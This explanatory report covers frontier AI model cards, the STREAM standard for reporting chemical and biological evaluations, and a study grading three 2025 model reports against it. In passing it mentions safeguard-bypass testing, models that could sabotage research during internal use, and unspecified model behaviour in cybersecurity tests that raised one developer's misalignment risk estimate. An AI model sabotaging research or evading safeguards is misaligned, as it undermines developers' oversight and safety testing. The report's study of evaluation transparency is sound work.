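# Transparency norms for frontier AI model cards and third-party endorsement of reporting standards

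## What model cards report, and why they are published

A model card is a document in which a developer describes an AI model, how it tested the model, and the results. Some developers call it a system card or a model report. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release, the public learns from the card whether the developer found signs that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. There is no common rule for how much a developer must include, though laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure.

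### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format because people who used a trained model in hiring, medicine or policing had almost no way of knowing where it would fail. The group presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and most writers date the proposal to that year. Their leading example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. Her later work with other researchers showed that such systems, which were already in use by then, made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

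The proposed card was one or two pages long and had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change the results (such as the people in a photograph or the type of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative analyses were the most demanding section for developers, because Mitchell and colleagues wanted error rates for each group of people and for combinations of groups. An overall accuracy figure can hide failures that affect only some groups.

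"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector that shows why it is useful to report results by group. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. The paper concludes that the detector might suit an application that picks out cheerful moments from a set of photographs, but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience. A second sample card compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. The paper uses this difference to argue for a new card with every release.

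Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended third-party audits.

The proposal suited models with one job. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and explains laboratory methods, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original guidance predates such models, and that its template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments. Developers have since filled that gap in their own ways, and at length. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 runs to page 246, with topics including chemical and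 biological weapons, hacking, child safety, political bias, honesty and the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health advice, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards through prompts, and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. It includes some results from outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, which totalled about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each.

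A card for a smile detector helped readers decide whether to use the model, whereas a frontier developer's card also explains the developer's decisions about release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the company treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, though not novel ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models.

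### What it takes to read a test score

Such judgments rest partly on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators can give the same benchmark to different models, or to people, and compare the scores.

One such benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of requests for help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47% on it, more than twice the 22.1% average of expert virologists, who had internet access and answered questions within their own specialities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biological tests that the research group Epoch AI published after the release of Claude Opus 4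 in 2025, gives the expert average. Without that average for comparison, a reader might conclude from a score of 47% that the model knows little virology.

The expert figure is a baseline against which to compare the model's score. Anthropic reports it in the Opus 4.8 card and counts any score at or above it as notable. But the baseline is valid only for the test the experts took. SecureBio's questions come in several formats, and Epoch AI notes that the experts had to select every correct answer from a list, which is harder for models than writing a free answer. A developer that let its model write free answers and then quoted the 22.1% as the baseline would be comparing scores from two different tests.

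A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and other steps evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses half the questions, or runs out of time, will look weaker than it is. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that single techniques, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, could raise its scores enough to rival those of much larger models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites that result as a reason for developers to describe elicitation in detail.

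Details about test conditions let outsiders question the results. In a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about a later Anthropic model, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources on the same task, and suggests that a larger allowance might have produced a higher score. This is unconfirmed, but nobody outside the company could have suspected it if Anthropic had not published the model's budget.

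### Who needs the results, and for what decision

The reasons for publishing this information differ by reader. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that disclosure should start from what its readers need. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a decision by the report's main users. Investors decide where to put capital, governments what to regulate, civil society groups what to campaign for, and AI researchers how to approach safety and security. They think benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, and that no single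 report can serve everyone.

This is a fair complaint about 200-page documents, but a weaker argument for cutting the technical detail. A specialist needs details such as the token budget to check a claim, even if no investor cares about them. Specialists also read on behalf of others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes analyses of these cards, many of which Campsie and colleagues call book-length. By the time of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was concentrating on whatever was new.

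A published model card lets outside specialists check the reasoning behind a developer's safety claim when they decide whether to accept it or press for more testing. For example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on LessWrong, agrees that this is probably right, but objects that the conclusion relies on the subjective judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. Test results are harder to check. Epoch AI found that it could do little more than take them on trust, even from the developers that shared most, and noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little.

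McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much and too little caution when deciding whether to restrict a model. An alarming score with no baseline could prompt a ban on a harmless model, and a bland assurance could let a dangerous one through. The stakes are highest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer often cannot withdraw them after release. The argument assumes that someone in government can interpret the results, which is one reason specialist bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute matter.

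Published results also give society time to prepare. Anthropic has reported that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on virology troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. A health agency or a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA could use a trend like that to decide how soon to strengthen its defences. The trend is visible only while developers keep running the same test in the same way, but they have good reason to replace a test once models reach its ceiling, as Epoch AI found they had on most of the public biological benchmarks. Scores on a harder test can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

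Researchers who build tests have a more practical interest in model cards, since they must choose which tests to run and how. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.8 card that two additional ways of scoring the RNA task distinguished between its recent models better than its earlier scores did. Another laboratory can adopt that improvement without rediscovering it, but only if the developer documents the change. McCaslin and colleagues complain that some model reports use significantly altered versions of published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Some details are too dangerous to publish, which limits this sharing.

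The last argument for disclosure is that it makes selective reporting harder, which matters to anyone deciding how much to trust a developer's claims. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with more supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. A developer could publish only the lower figure without lying. If it also had to list the conditions it tried, or state that it tried no others, it could not hide the second test without making a false statement. Most known cases of cherry-picking involve ordinary performance benchmarks, where companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. McCaslin and colleagues present the same behaviour in safety testing as a future concern, but they warn that results from a model with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous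 than it would be if someone bypassed them.

McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries as evidence that companies will mislead when the stakes are high. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Tobacco companies promoted the safety of smoking with flawed research and selective funding of scientists. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. These cases show that a company can use what looks like scientific testing to hide a danger, and that people can be harmed as a result. They do not show that AI developers are doing this, and some support reporting rules better than others. Vioxx supports them best, because the data existed and fuller disclosure would have exposed them. Volkswagen rigged the test itself, so even a complete report of its results would have contained false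 numbers, and only someone able to test the cars independently could have caught the problem.

### Four questions about one document

People who argue about model cards often conflate four questions: whether a report exists, whether it is complete, whether the tests were good, and whether the model is safe.

Whether a report exists is the easiest thing to check. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. This leaves outsiders with nothing to examine, though it does not prove that the models are dangerous or that nobody tested them.

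Published model cards can leave out important safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 model cards, found that more than 90% included technical categories of information, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without reporting the tests or the failures observed. Even long cards can omit details that readers need to interpret a result. In one trial reported in the Claude Opus 4 card, people working with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the danger threshold at five times that score, or 125%. Epoch AI could not tell whether a score that high was possible because the card did not give the scale's range.

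A complete report can still describe poor tests. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, provided readers get enough information to discover the flaws. For example, ProtocolQA, a public benchmark that several developers have used, asks models to find artificial errors that its designers put into published laboratory protocols. A full description of that procedure would not answer Epoch AI's objection that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Grading can also be faulty. On one biological test in the Opus 4.8 card, a stronger model scored far lower than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to an automated grading script that had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach.

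Safety is the hardest of the four to measure, because even a good test covers only part of what would have to happen for a model to cause harm. Written questions do not test hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment, and Epoch AI concluded that the tests it reviewed neither gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons nor ruled it out. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A developer may also learn something after testing that changes its assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had left the company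 less certain.

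## STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It lists 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can use it when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

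One co-author had already written a checklist for analysing companies' test reports. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, drawing on shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

### Scope and goals

Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, and the grader looks only at the model report. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its report. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to find all the evidence in one place. This makes long reports longer, although a developer can describe its threat scenarios, model versions and usual test conditions once for all its benchmarks.

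STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so the group warns against using it to decide whether a model is safe. They limited its scope partly to keep the standard easy to use and partly because their team could only take on so much in a first version.

Before drafting, the group set four goals. One was to make it hard for a developer to comply in appearance only. They avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, and chose ones with checkable answers, such as whether it gives the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Another goal was to spare safety teams extra work. The criteria mostly concern facts that a team should already have after a careful test, and many of the group's sample answers took only a few sentences. The paper includes a three-page fill-in template and recommends that an outside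 firm hired to run a test complete the parts it knows best.

These goals conflict, because making the questions more precise makes the list longer. The expanded checklist at the back of the paper divides the 28 criteria into more than a hundred items, twelve of them on elicitation methods. A developer that reports ten benchmarks must go through many of those items ten times. Judging by the sample answers, each item takes little effort to report, but the total could still be a burden for a small team shortly before a release.

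McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to avoid requiring developers to publish dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They changed or removed criteria that specialists had flagged, and a developer can earn credit for a withheld detail if an independent body attests to it. Finally, they wanted different graders to give the same report similar grades. Five people used a near-final draft to grade two recent model reports, and the group then clarified the wording.

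### What the 28 criteria cover

Three criteria concern the link between a test and a real danger. The developer should state the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the ability under test. One of the paper's invented examples is a small group with no more than undergraduate scientific training and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The developer should also state what score would suggest that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability, and give a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. Without these facts, a reader cannot judge how relevant the test is to making a weapon, or what result would have worried the developer. For full credit, the developer must also say when it set the threshold, because a developer that had already seen the score could set the threshold just above it.

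The largest group, with nine criteria, covers how the test was built and marked. Every report should give the number of questions, the answer format and the origin of the answer key. Six further criteria apply to tests with open answers, three if people mark them and three if another AI model does. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a score reflects the model's ability or the marking. An answer key that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar units lowers scores, and a lenient one lets a model earn points by guessing. Research that McCaslin and colleagues cite found that AI graders give higher marks to models from their own family, which matters when a developer uses one of its own models to mark another. If people did the marking, the report should give their qualifications, how closely they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model.

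The three criteria on elicitation cover the version of the model, the safeguards in place during the test, and the steps the team took to get the best performance. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the team tested an early, weaker version, left on safeguards that made it refuse questions, or made little effort to get its best performance. But removing the safeguards does not always produce the highest score. On two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better than the version without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both. Their requirements for full credit include reporting the tools and supporting software the model had, its limits on time or tokens, and the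 settings that control randomness in its answers.

Three more criteria cover the scores. The report should give the average or best result, a measure of statistical uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results of any tests under substantially different conditions. Otherwise the reader cannot distinguish a stable ability from a lucky run, or know whether the developer has published its most worrying result. An average describes the model's typical behaviour, but the best score can matter more in this field because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. The expanded checklist, unlike the paper's main text, also requires developers to say whether the report includes the highest score they obtained under any condition, and whether they checked the model's training data for the benchmark's questions.

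Five criteria cover baselines, and three of these apply to tests that people have also taken. The report should say how many people took part, what they knew, how the organisers recruited them, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. A baseline without these details can mislead, because bored or rushed experts score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is, which developers have reason to dislike.

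If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison. Export controls might make it hard to recruit participants, for example, or earlier models might already have far outperformed experts. The easiest substitute is an earlier model's score, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that a series of such comparisons can hide a high level of ability, because each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last.

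The last five criteria concern the developer's conclusions, and a report can meet them once for all its benchmarks. It should state the model's risk level, which evidence mattered most and what the developer did as a result. It should also describe the results that would have led to a higher risk level, and say whether the developer had registered those conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. Without this, readers cannot tell whether any result would have changed the decision. Under the remaining criteria, the report should forecast how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and what its members disagreed about. For open-weight models, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, because outsiders can keep modifying them.

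### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details for full credit. A report earns 0.5 points for a criterion if it meets the minimum, and 1 point if it also gives all or most of the further details. If it misses any part of the minimum, it earns nothing. The grader scores each benchmark separately, but scores the criteria on conclusions once for the whole report.

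STREAM's criterion on statistical uncertainty requires at least a measure such as a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true average), along with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs and numerical values that readers do not have to estimate from a chart. If a team reports running the test ten times but gives no measure of uncertainty, the report earns 0, because meeting a full-credit requirement does not make up for missing the minimum.

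No single benchmark can be subject to all 28 STREAM criteria, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline is subject to 19, while a test with open answers, one type of grader and a human baseline is subject to 23. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three real reports and found that the number of applicable criteria fell within that range.

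McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns "satisfied", the full point, on every criterion. They reason that each criterion covers information an outsider needs to understand, question or repeat a test, so detail in one place cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. A perfect account of the marking, for example, does not show whether the model had enough time to finish. They added the half point to recognise developers' honest but incomplete efforts, and because incomplete information can still be useful.

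Total points are unreliable because they don't show whether a report satisfies every criterion. If 20 criteria apply to a test, a report that meets the minimum on all of them earns 10 points, and so does a report that earns full credit on ten and nothing on the rest. The first report gives readers the basic facts about the whole test, while the second could leave out the baseline and all the elicitation details. Requiring reports to satisfy every criterion prevents the second report's developer from presenting its 10 points as adequate disclosure.

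The requirement is harder to defend for some criteria than for others. A reader can check a benchmark score without a forecast of the next model's abilities or the number of days the safety team had to discuss the score. Those details help the reader judge how carefully the developer made its decision, not whether the test result is believable. Under the strict rule, a report that omits only the forecast gets the same overall verdict as one that omits every test condition. A reader therefore learns much more from the individual grades than from the overall verdict.

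### One model with several scores

The earlier example of selective reporting used invented scores of 47.3% and 63.7%, with no human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues invent a baseline in a separate sample, where 15 experts average 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). If all these figures came from a single test, the conclusion could depend on which score the developer reported. In this combined example, the model takes the test under three sets of conditions.

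| Conditions (all figures invented) | Model's score (95% interval) | Model minus experts, in percentage points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 47.3% (42.1 to 52.5) | −14.7 (−26.2 to −3.2) |
| Additional supporting software | 52.6% (47.9 to 57.3) | −9.4 (−20.7 to +1.9) |
| Additional software, more resources and the best of five attempts | 63.7% (58.9 to 68.5) | +1.7 (−9.7 to +13.1) |

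The differences in the last column are not in the paper but were calculated from the two averages. If the errors in those averages are independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Under standard conditions, the margins are 5.2 points for the model and 10.3 for the experts, so the margin for the difference is √(5.2² + 10.3²), or about 11.5 points.

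All three scores come from the same model, but a developer that reports only the 47.3% can say that the model performs worse than experts. That gap is probably real, because the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. This holds even though the separate intervals for the model and the experts overlap slightly, between 51.7% and 52.5%. With additional software, the interval for the difference includes zero and the evidence for a gap is weak. At 63.7%, the model's average is slightly above the experts', and the test cannot distinguish the two.

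The choice of score could also change what the developer does next. In another of the paper's invented samples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while a higher score calls for further testing. Under that rule, the developer could set its concerns aside at 47.3% but would have to keep testing at 63.7%.

The highest score may not be the fairest one. In the paper's sample text, "best of five" means that the team generates five answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest mark. Someone trying to make a weapon would have no answer key for choosing the best answer. Repeated attempts alone can also raise a score a great deal. If a model had a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, at least one of five answers would be right about 83% of the time. The experts' 62% is presumably for one attempt each,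 which would make the comparison with 63.7% favor the model. But a determined attacker might well use additional software, which the standard score doesn't account for. Readers need all three results, and the conditions for each, to decide which is closest to the threat.

If a developer published the 47.3% with its interval and number of runs but did not mention the other conditions, it could earn full credit for its summary statistics and uncertainty measure. It would earn 0 for alternative conditions, because it neither reported such tests nor said it had run none. A grader could tell from the zero that a higher score might exist, but not what it was.

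Even a published interval can give a false sense of precision. *New Report*, an announcement of new guidance on benchmark statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common methods can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty. The invented interval for the model comes from repeated runs of the whole benchmark, so it may capture only how much the model's answers vary on the same questions. Estimating how the model would do on other questions of the same kind would require a wider interval. On a test with 48 questions, the length used in another of the paper's samples, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points instead of 5.2. STREAM requires developers to report the number of runs but does not explicitly require them to say which of these two uncertainties their interval describes.

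### Full marks for a weak test

A bad test could score well under STREAM. Suppose a developer writes a benchmark with 12 questions, has an AI model mark the answers without checking it against human graders, and tries only one set of test conditions. The developer can earn the point for the number of questions by reporting that number. It can earn the point for validating the grader by admitting that it did no validation and briefly explaining why. Under the standard's main text, it can earn the point for alternative test conditions in the same way.

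McCaslin and colleagues accept this as long as readers can discover the flaws. In the example, a specialist would quickly see that 12 questions and an unchecked grader are weak grounds for a safety claim. This is an improvement over a report that gives only a percentage, but it depends on a specialist reading the report and on other people not mistaking a high transparency grade for approval of the test.

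Graders also have to take the report's contents largely on trust. Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a developer that changes a benchmark's recommended method must disclose the change, but if it doesn't, a grader may have no way of knowing that the requirement applied. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions are hard to observe and may not affect the score. A developer could therefore score better by hiding a change than by disclosing it without the required justification. STREAM can reveal visible gaps in a report, but finding a hidden change requires access to the test records or an attempt to repeat the test.

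Grading still involves judgement. Many criteria call for a "brief" description, and the one on elicitation calls for a high degree of detail, so graders must decide how much is enough. The phrase "all or most" in the rule for full credit leaves them a similar choice. When Reed and colleagues applied the detailed checklist, they concluded that some subjective judgement was unavoidable and that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. All three had helped to write the standard, according to its list of authors, so their disagreements did not come from unfamiliarity with it.

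McCaslin and colleagues aimed for independent graders to agree in most cases. They do not report how often the five graders in their trial agreed, although STREAM requires developers that use human graders to report this. Without that figure, a small difference between two reports' grades is hard to interpret because it could come from the graders. Graders have much less room to disagree about whether a report is missing a baseline or a sample question.

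### Evidence outside the standard

Version 1 does not cover red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, or human trials, in which people attempt a task with and without help from AI. McCaslin and colleagues left both out because these methods raise additional reporting questions. Many of the criteria would still be useful for such studies, but the group says they would not be enough and some would need changes.

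This is a substantial omission because benchmarks may not be the main evidence for a developer's decision. In the paper's invented risk assessment, a trial with novices is the primary evidence, red-teaming is important, and a public benchmark is only supporting evidence. A developer in that position could meet every STREAM criterion for its benchmark and still describe its most important study poorly. It would have to mention the trial when explaining its conclusions, but the standard does not cover how to report the trial's participants, tasks or results.

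An appendix to the paper offers preliminary advice on human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Trials are harder to control than benchmarks because participants can behave in ways that spoil the comparison. Participants in the group without AI may use a commercial chatbot at home. Those in the AI group may not realise they can upload photographs of a failed experiment, in which case the trial would understate how much the model could help them. In a shared laboratory, one person can contaminate equipment and ruin another's samples. Developers may also recruit their own employees, who are likely to have better technical skills than many attackers.

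For human trials, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how they recruited participants, what AI training the participants had, which models they used, whether safeguards were active, and how the organisers monitored compliance. They also direct developers to existing reporting rules for clinical trials. The advice has no scoring system, so a developer cannot claim to have met a STREAM standard for human trials.

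Other researchers have since worked on that gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to use AI or go without it, and notes that STREAM excludes such trials. The guidelines are separate from STREAM and cover trial design as well as reporting, so a fully reported trial could still fail to meet them. For example, they recommend keeping the model version fixed throughout a study, and they set a stricter statistical threshold for new causal claims (0.005) than the 0.05 that many scientific fields use. STREAM deliberately avoids judging whether a test was good enough.

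Developers also tend to publish model reports when they release a model, although their staff may have been using it for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for that period. The standard covers the risks that a model sabotages research or that an employee misuses it, and it recommends STREAM for reporting on chemical and biological risks. Another standard can thus adopt STREAM's criteria for one type of evidence without the group that wrote STREAM having to extend them.

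STREAM appears to have no second version and no official edition for hacking, loss of control over AI or other risks. Version 1 was still the latest when Reed and two colleagues used it in October 2025. In January 2026, the website of GovAI, a research organisation where two of the three worked, listed only the chemical and biological edition. The criteria on model versions, test conditions and baselines could probably be used for other benchmarks with modest changes. The sections on threats would need more work, because an attacker looking for software flaws faces different obstacles from one trying to grow a virus.

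McCaslin and colleagues described version 1 as a starting point and expected to update it as testing methods improved. They noted that human trials were becoming more important as models approached the top scores on many benchmarks. If developers rely more on such trials while the standard stays the same, a complete STREAM report will cover a smaller share of the evidence behind their decisions.

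## Three model reports from 2025 graded against STREAM

Two months after STREAM appeared, Reed and colleagues used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted to know what developers already disclosed about their chemical and biological tests, where extra detail would noticeably help readers, and which of STREAM's requirements might be hard to meet. The companies published their reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so a low grade does not mean a company ignored the standard.

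### How the grading worked

A report qualified if it was public, covered a frontier model, contained relevant information about chemical and biological tests, and came from a company that had publicly committed to testing for those risks. Reed and colleagues graded one report from each of three companies, a limit they set for practical reasons. These rules favoured the more open developers. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little about these tests to compare with STREAM, so a random sample of the industry would probably have scored lower.

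For most tests, two of the three researchers graded independently. For each element of a criterion, they noted the text, table or figure that supported their judgement, and wrote a short reason for the grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They were short of time, so only one of them graded the Gemini report before the meeting. The report with the lowest grades therefore had the least independent checking, although all three researchers discussed it in detail.

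The researchers then sent each company's safety team a summary of the grades and reasons, and considered any objections before finalising the grades. This step helps catch details that graders overlooked in a long document, but it is less likely to correct a grade that is too generous, because a company has little reason to object to one. Five days after the paper first appeared, Reed and colleagues posted a second version with a spreadsheet of the detailed assessment, which lets readers contest individual judgements.

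All three researchers co-authored STREAM, so they had a stake in the standard looking both necessary and achievable. Mixed grades would suggest that it is both. Similar grades from people who had no part in STREAM would be stronger evidence.

### What the companies disclosed

STREAM has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues give their overall results out of 23, the most that normally apply to one test. They do not explain how they get from 28 to 23, but the summary table by McCaslin and colleagues suggests that they exclude one of the two sets of three marking criteria and the two criteria for tests without a human baseline.

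For each of the 23 criteria, the researchers took the best grade that any test in any of the three reports had earned. This method is generous, since one well-described test in one report is enough. Developers fully met eight criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven on any test. A developer that matched the best of these reports on every criterion would still earn only 12 of 23 points under STREAM's scoring rules, which give one point for each criterion fully met and half a point for each partly met.

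No single test came close to the combined result. The table gives the best-documented tests in each report.

| Model | Best-documented tests | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, with open answers | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | A selection from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tests | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and a public test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 (26%) |

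The gap between o3 and Opus 4 deserves little weight because it comes entirely from the number of criteria that applied to each. Those numbers seem inconsistent with STREAM's table. OpenAI had rewritten ProtocolQA to require open answers, which a person or a model would normally have to mark, so 22 or 23 criteria should have applied. The original ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, is multiple choice, so at most 20 should apply to it. It is safer to treat the two reports as roughly equal, and Gemini's as well behind.

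Disclosure also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 criteria for ProtocolQA but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores. Reed and colleagues call gaps like these "low hanging fruit". A developer can often fill them by copying a competitor's practice or repeating a few facts from the benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions.

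The seven criteria that nobody met are probably harder to satisfy. Reed and colleagues single out three: a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. They suggest that developers may leave out sample questions because they fear revealing something dangerous, or because a published question could end up in a later model's training data. The second risk is much smaller when developers publish one question rather than the whole test. Developers may also leave out elicitation details because they consider their methods commercially valuable.

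The missing conditions for a different conclusion probably have another cause. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but had not directly stated how results above and below them would combine into a higher or lower risk level. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Both companies could reasonably reply that the science is not yet mature enough for a fixed rule, and that experts should weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that developers publish in advance an example of evidence that would signal a substantially higher risk. A developer could still change its mind, but readers would see that it had and could ask why.

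Some of the paper's criterion numbers don't match STREAM's table. The sample question is criterion 1(iii) in the table, but the paper also calls it 1(i) and 1(ii). The paper cites 5(ii-a) for human scores, which belong under 5(i-b). The descriptions beside the numbers leave little doubt about which criterion the researchers meant.

### How missing details change a result

Reed and colleagues worked through one example from each report. OpenAI had tested o3 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader could conclude that the newer model was no better at virology problems. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio later tested both models in this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

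The researchers suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models. That is plausible, though 59% would be a low ceiling. The format may also not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's early version had a slightly different set of questions and a different organisation ran the second test. Nor is the example a clear case of poor disclosure, since OpenAI stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI could still have explained how the format might affect the scores, as it did when it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers.

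OpenAI has since used a harder format. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-science research model, lists a "multi-select" virology troubleshooting test. SecureBio's recommendation could have prompted the change as easily as the 2025 study.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Its charts showed that the new model did somewhat better on each test, but not whether any of the models was good enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added expert scores for the six tests from three research papers that were public before the Gemini report came out. With Google DeepMind's figures unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Pro now appeared to beat the experts on three tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

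The researchers disclose beneath their chart that the experts took the harder format of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. The experts would probably have scored higher if they had needed to find only one correct answer, so the chart overstates how well Gemini did against them. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 points lower in SecureBio's test than in the company's own, which gives a rough idea of how much the format can matter. The other five comparisons do not have this known mismatch. Under criterion 5(i-b), developers should describe any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took.

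The example from Anthropic's report is a private test of 33 questions written by the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic wrote that it covers biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Because the test is private and Anthropic gave no sample question, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether a broad summary would earn full marks. The same score would be far more worrying on a test of detailed planning than on one of textbook knowledge. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in earlier work on biological threats.

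Anthropic published the number of questions, which is enough for a reader to work out how precise the score was. A sample question would not have shown this. On a test with 33 questions, each one is worth about three percentage points. If the questions are a random sample of those Deloitte could have asked, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points at 95% confidence.

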